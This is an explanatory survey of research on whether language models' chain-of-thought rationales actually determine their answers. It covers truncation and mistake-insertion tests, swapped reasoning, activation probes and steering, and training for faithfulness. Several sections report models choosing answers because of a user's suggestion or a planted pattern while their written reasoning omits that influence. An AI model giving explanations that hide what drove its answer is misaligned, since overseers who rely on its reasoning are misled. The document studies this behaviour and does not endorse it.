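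Rewording the original rationale would show whether the effect depends on its content or whether any unfamiliar text would produce it. Shuffling the options would identify a position bias. Neither the swap nor these controls can distinguish a rationale the model ignored from one that accurately reports a decision it had already made. That requires changing the input, such as by removing the orange vehicles from the photograph. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) intervened on the visual and textual steps of a vision-language model's reasoning and measured how much its prediction changed.

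Liang and colleagues came close to such a test when they checked the human rationales for A-OKVQA. Both models answered almost perfectly when given those rationales, so both can use a rationale someone else wrote, though they may only be copying the answer if the rationale gives it away.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that this copying can be strong in text-only maths problems. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, accuracy fell to nearly zero for several models with about 7 billion parameters, the size used in the order experiment. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. To avoid such copying, a swapped rationale for "police" should describe flashing lights or officers without using the word "police".

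## Altering the rationale to see whether the answer changes

Researchers have mostly tried such swaps with chains of thought in text-only models, keeping the input and the explain-first order fixed.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried four ways of altering the rationale. Their main model, a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, wrote 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers then prompted it for the single most likely answer.

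### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Each test starts from a chain of thought that the model wrote itself:

- **Truncation** keeps only the first few sentences, or none, and asks for the answer.
- **An inserted mistake** replaces one sentence with a version that contains an error. The model continues from there and then answers.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the opening sentences, using a model that hasn't seen the question. The original model then continues and answers.
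- **Filler text** replaces the whole chain with a row of dots.

In one question, 30% of an invented population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues scored truncation by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning they kept, then measuring the area above the curve. Suppose the answers match 50% of the time with no reasoning, 70% after one sentence, 90% after two and always after all three. The area is then about 0.22. If the answer never changes, the area is zero.

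| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
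| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems in AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science tasks. How much the answer depended on the reasoning did not simply follow how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet truncating it affected the answer more than on any other task except AQuA.

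Inserting mistakes had a larger effect than truncation on all eight tasks. One likely reason is that a false sentence can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without any reasoning. Chance may also contribute, because the model writes a new ending to the chain after the mistake, and two chains for the same question can reach different answers.

The mistake test can also miss cases where the answer depends on the rationale. If the model corrects the error in the next sentence, it may base its answer on the corrected text. The answer then stays the same even though it depends on what the model wrote.

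Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every task, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't seem to come from information hidden in its exact wording. Putting dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, however many were used, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier test on LaMDA.

### Larger models and easier problems

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by removing all the reasoning, the simplest form of truncation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than any other size they tried, the smallest of which had 810 million parameters. They suspect that the smaller models couldn't use reasoning well and that the largest could often answer confidently without it.

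Results on addition problems, whose difficulty is easy to control, support this. Larger models changed their answers less often, and models of any given size did so less often on easier problems.

Bentham and colleagues found similar patterns in other model families but at different sizes. On multiple-choice questions, reliance on reasoning peaked at about 1 billion parameters in the Pythia family, and in Llama 2 it was already falling between 7 and 70 billion. Reliance probably depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, and 13 billion parameters doesn't seem to be a special size.

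### Supplying the reasoning for a different question

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) gave models reasoning generated for a slightly different question. One original question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. They replaced "Vulcan" with "Neptune" and generated reasoning for the new question, which described Poseidon and Neptune as gods of the sea. They then put this reasoning after the original question about Vulcan.

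They measured the result as an indirect effect, meaning an effect of the question that passes through the reasoning:

indirect effect = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the swapped reasoning

The figures are percentage points, with each model using its own reasoning.

| Model | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | GSM8K (maths) | Causal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
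| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |

Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the swapped steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones. Its low figure on GSM8K therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the reasoning, since a model can also resist a bad rationale by detecting the errors in it.

The indirect effect also can't exceed the accuracy a model starts with. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's effect fell from 65.6 points for two-step problems to 21 for six-step ones, and LLaMA-3-70B's fell from 66.9 to 37.5. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning is less faithful, but the effect could also have shrunk because the models solved fewer of the long problems to begin with.

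Paul and colleagues gave smaller models reasoning written by GPT-4. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points, while its chat version had only 1.4. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models rely less on reasoning. But ChatGPT, which also had that training, had an indirect effect of 57.8 points in the same test, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Cues that the rationale leaves out

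A rationale may omit what led the model to write it, even when the answer depends on that rationale. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the correct option in every worked example was "(A)", the models tended to write reasoning that justified "(A)" for a new question, without mentioning the pattern. They did much the same when a user suggested an answer.

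Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of cue on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. A user's suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points. Putting a black square next to the right answers in the worked examples and next to a wrong answer in the new question raised it by 52 points.

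They also inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. This raised the rate at which the model gave that answer by 33 points, even though the prompt made clear that the answer might be wrong. An answer already in context can therefore shape the reasoning that follows and, through it, the model's next answer.

Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5 or one of two fine-tuned versions of it followed a cue. For most kinds of cue, no response mentioned the cue as an influence. GPT-3.5 acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 4% of cases.

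In one example, GPT-3.5 first wrote that oil spills usually leave plants with fewer nutrients. When a cue favored another option, it wrote that the oil could break down and increase the nutrients. The new argument may well have caused the new answer, but it did not include the cue.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on prompts that contained a suggestion, paired with reasoning the model had written when the suggestion was absent. The effect of suggestions fell from 23 points to 3, and the average effect of the eight other cues fell from 43 to 27. However, the model was no more likely to mention a suggestion that did influence it.

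### Reading the answer before the rationale

Other researchers look for the answer inside the network before the model starts writing. They record activations (the numbers each layer computes) and train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict the eventual answer from them.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had two possible answers. One task asked whether a sentence about a historical event contained an anachronism. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning.

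For 50 questions that each model had answered correctly, they also replaced the reasoning with either dots or a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by false reasoning |
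|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports events | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes detect more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right about anachronisms only 67% of the time, but the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of the wrong answers too.

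The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4% there without reasoning and 89.6% with it. This suggests that the models worked out more of these answers while writing their reasoning.

The results with dots don't fully fit the model's accuracy with and without reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logical deduction with reasoning and 72.4% without it, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have needed the reasoning. Yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers. The prompt with dots still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped the model answer directly.

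Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answers by steering the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" and added the difference, or its negative, to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. In others, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it.

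Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still steering the model when it gave its final answer, so the steering may have influenced the answer directly. Cases where the reasoning stayed correct are therefore uncertain evidence that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning.

Results for reasoning models are mixed. With GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool, sometimes before the first word of reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the reversed decision.

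*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, reports a case where the decision formed late. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes did no better than a classifier that used only the text, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUC rose to 0.976. But by then the activations may contain information copied from the text the model has written, so a late probe can't show that the decision existed independently of that text.

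### Following the answer as the rationale unfolds

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the answer using only the model's output probabilities. After each step of reasoning, they asked for an answer and recorded the probability of the one the model eventually gave. If the steps are r₁ to r_N and the final answer is y, the confidence after step i is

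cᵢ = p(y | x, r₁, …, rᵢ)

A flat line suggests that the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason. The study compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and distilled models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered common sense, law school admission tests and graduate-level science.

On average, the final answer differed from the initial one in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models, but the rates varied widely between tasks. The table gives accuracy before and after reasoning for three models with 32 billion parameters.

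| Model | Commonsense | Graduate science | Analytical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 87 → 86 | 36 → 47 | 34 → 36 |
| QwQ, reasoning | 84 → 87 | 40 → 64 | 40 → 93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, distilled | 19 → 86 | 38 → 61 | 37 → 80 |

QwQ's accuracy on analytical reasoning rose by 53 points, so reasoning must have changed at least 53% of its answers there. Reasoning added little on commonsense questions. Reasoning training may therefore make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning mainly when it can't solve the problem immediately.

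The distilled model scored 19% on commonsense questions, about what guessing among five options would give. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 87% without reasoning. Distillation may have made the model worse at answering directly, which would inflate its apparent reliance on reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added cues, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and selected the cases where the answer changed to match the cue. In some distilled models, the probability of the suggested answer rose during the reasoning even when the reasoning never acknowledged the cue, so the reasoning apparently guided the answer without revealing the cue's influence. With QwQ, the probability was often high from the start and stayed there, even when the reasoning credited the cue, so the reasoning apparently did little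 to guide the answer.

Reasoning training made acknowledgement more common. On commonsense questions, QwQ acknowledged the professor's influence in about 42% of these cases, after a correction for chance, compared with 2% for the instruction-tuned model.

In a larger study, *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning. They trained a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, asked the model to answer early, and had another language model look for an answer in the text alone.

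On MMLU, the probe and the early answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

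How early the probe could predict the answer also depended on model size. On MMLU, it could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the reasoning, but for a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. This agrees with the earlier finding that models rely less on reasoning when a task is easy for them.

For one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability above 90% from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. For a question about Python 3, the model initially favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's probability for that answer rose to 90%, but at step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another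 answer.

### Why an early answer doesn't make the rationale idle

The Python example shows that a model can be highly confident in an answer and still change it because of something it writes later. Even when an early prediction of the answer is accurate, the answer may still depend completely on the text.

Suppose a model initially leans towards "entailment" or "neutral" for each pair like the one about the truck. It writes a rationale that supports this leaning 95% of the time, then bases its answer entirely on the rationale. A probe that detects the leaning will predict 95% of the final answers. Yet if an experimenter replaced every rationale with one for the other label, every answer would change.

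*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use for its prediction. Steering is stronger evidence, but it can change an answer by changing the rationale first, as may have happened in the example of Messi as a basketball player.

How much altering a rationale changes the answer depends on the alteration. On anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed 6% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, while false reasoning changed 78%. The model usually gave the same answer without its reasoning, but it also usually followed reasoning that supported a different answer. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer but can still change it.

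The opposite mistake is to assume that if altering the rationale changes the answer, the model's answers normally depend on its rationales. A model may follow an inserted false statement that it would never have written itself, yet in ordinary use its reasoning might only confirm an answer it already had.

Some answers also change for trivial reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that models can respond to small differences in spacing or punctuation, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. An experiment that swaps rationales therefore needs the same kind of baseline as one that compares the two orders.

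### Training a small model to follow its rationale

How much the answer depends on the rationale can change even when the order stays the same. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained 3-billion-parameter T5 models on rationales from a 20-billion-parameter teacher model, GPT-NeoX. The T5 models always wrote the rationale before the answer.

Wang and colleagues worried that a student would learn to answer straight from the question, because each training question always has the same correct answer. So they also had the teacher write a rationale r′ for a wrong answer y′, and trained the student to give y′ after it. In outline, the training raises two probabilities:

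- p(r, y | x), for the ordinary rationale r and the correct answer y;
- p(y′ | x, r′), for the wrong answer after a rationale that supports it.

The question is the same in both cases, so the student has to use the rationale to tell which answer to give. However, Wang and colleagues also marked each example as "factual" or "counterfactual". The student could take a shortcut and learn to follow the rationale only when an example is marked "counterfactual".

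Wang and colleagues also improved the teacher's rationales. Before the change, the teacher explained why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries by writing that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. The researchers then favored words that were more probable when the teacher had the correct answer than when it had a wrong one. Human judges found that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

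To test how much each student's answer depended on its rationale, they replaced half the rationale's tokens with random ones. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human rationales by only about 1.1 points. Accuracy dropped more for students trained on the improved rationales. The counterfactual training increased the drop further, so it worked despite the shortcut. It also made students benefit more from good rationales supplied by the teacher, and left their normal accuracy about the same.

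Larger student models were more accurate, but their rationales scored lower on a version of the simulatability test by Hase and colleagues. This test can't show whether a rationale influenced the answer.

Paul and colleagues used a similar idea in FRODO, which has two small models. One learns to prefer correct reasoning steps over misleading or irrelevant ones. The other reads the question and the steps, and learns to answer through three objectives:

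- give the correct answer after correct steps;
- give the matching wrong answer after misleading steps;
- score the correct answer higher after correct steps than after misleading ones, by at least a fixed margin.

The results below are for T5 with 3 billion parameters. To measure the indirect effect, Paul and colleagues used reasoning written by GPT-4.

| Training | Indirect effect, StrategyQA | Indirect effect, QuaRel | Accuracy, StrategyQA | Accuracy, QuaRel |
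|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning and answers | 32.2 | 29.2 | 65.1 | 84.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 | 82.1 | 93.5 |

Compared with ordinary training on reasoning and answers, FRODO increased the indirect effect by 7.7 points on StrategyQA and by 2 on QuaRel. When FRODO was trained without the objective for misleading steps, the effect on StrategyQA was 34.6, so that objective accounts for much of the increase. Some of the remaining increase may come from better performance with correct reasoning.

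### Thinking before a visible answer

Reasoning models make it harder to tell which order an experiment tested, because a reply that opens with the answer may follow long reasoning that the user never sees.

Write t for the thinking, y for the answer and e for the rationale in the reply. The two visible orders are then:

- answer first: p(t | x) · p(y | x, t) · p(e | x, t, y)
- rationale first: p(t | x) · p(e | x, t) · p(y | x, t, e)

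The model's thinking can influence the answer under both orders. Even when the visible rationale comes first, the model may already have chosen an answer in its thinking. If so, it writes that rationale after choosing the answer, as in predict-then-explain.

Reasoning that doesn't appear in the reply can contribute a lot to the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues told models to give the answer on the first line of the reply, after thinking. QwQ's accuracy on analytical reasoning was 93% after thinking and only 40% without it. Someone who saw only replies that followed this instruction would see the answer first, and could wrongly conclude that the model solved these problems without reasoning beforehand.

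Altering the visible rationale doesn't test whether the answer depends on the thinking. Even if the rationale comes before the answer, the model can still take its answer from the unaltered thinking, which remains in context. An experimenter would have to turn the thinking off or hold it fixed to test the visible rationale alone. Testing the thinking would require altering it and letting the model write a new reply.

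The thinking can also mix the two orders. A model may propose an answer in the first few lines and check it in the rest. Those later lines are a rationale written after an answer, but they can still change the final answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, changed its answer after writing that the question was about Python 3.
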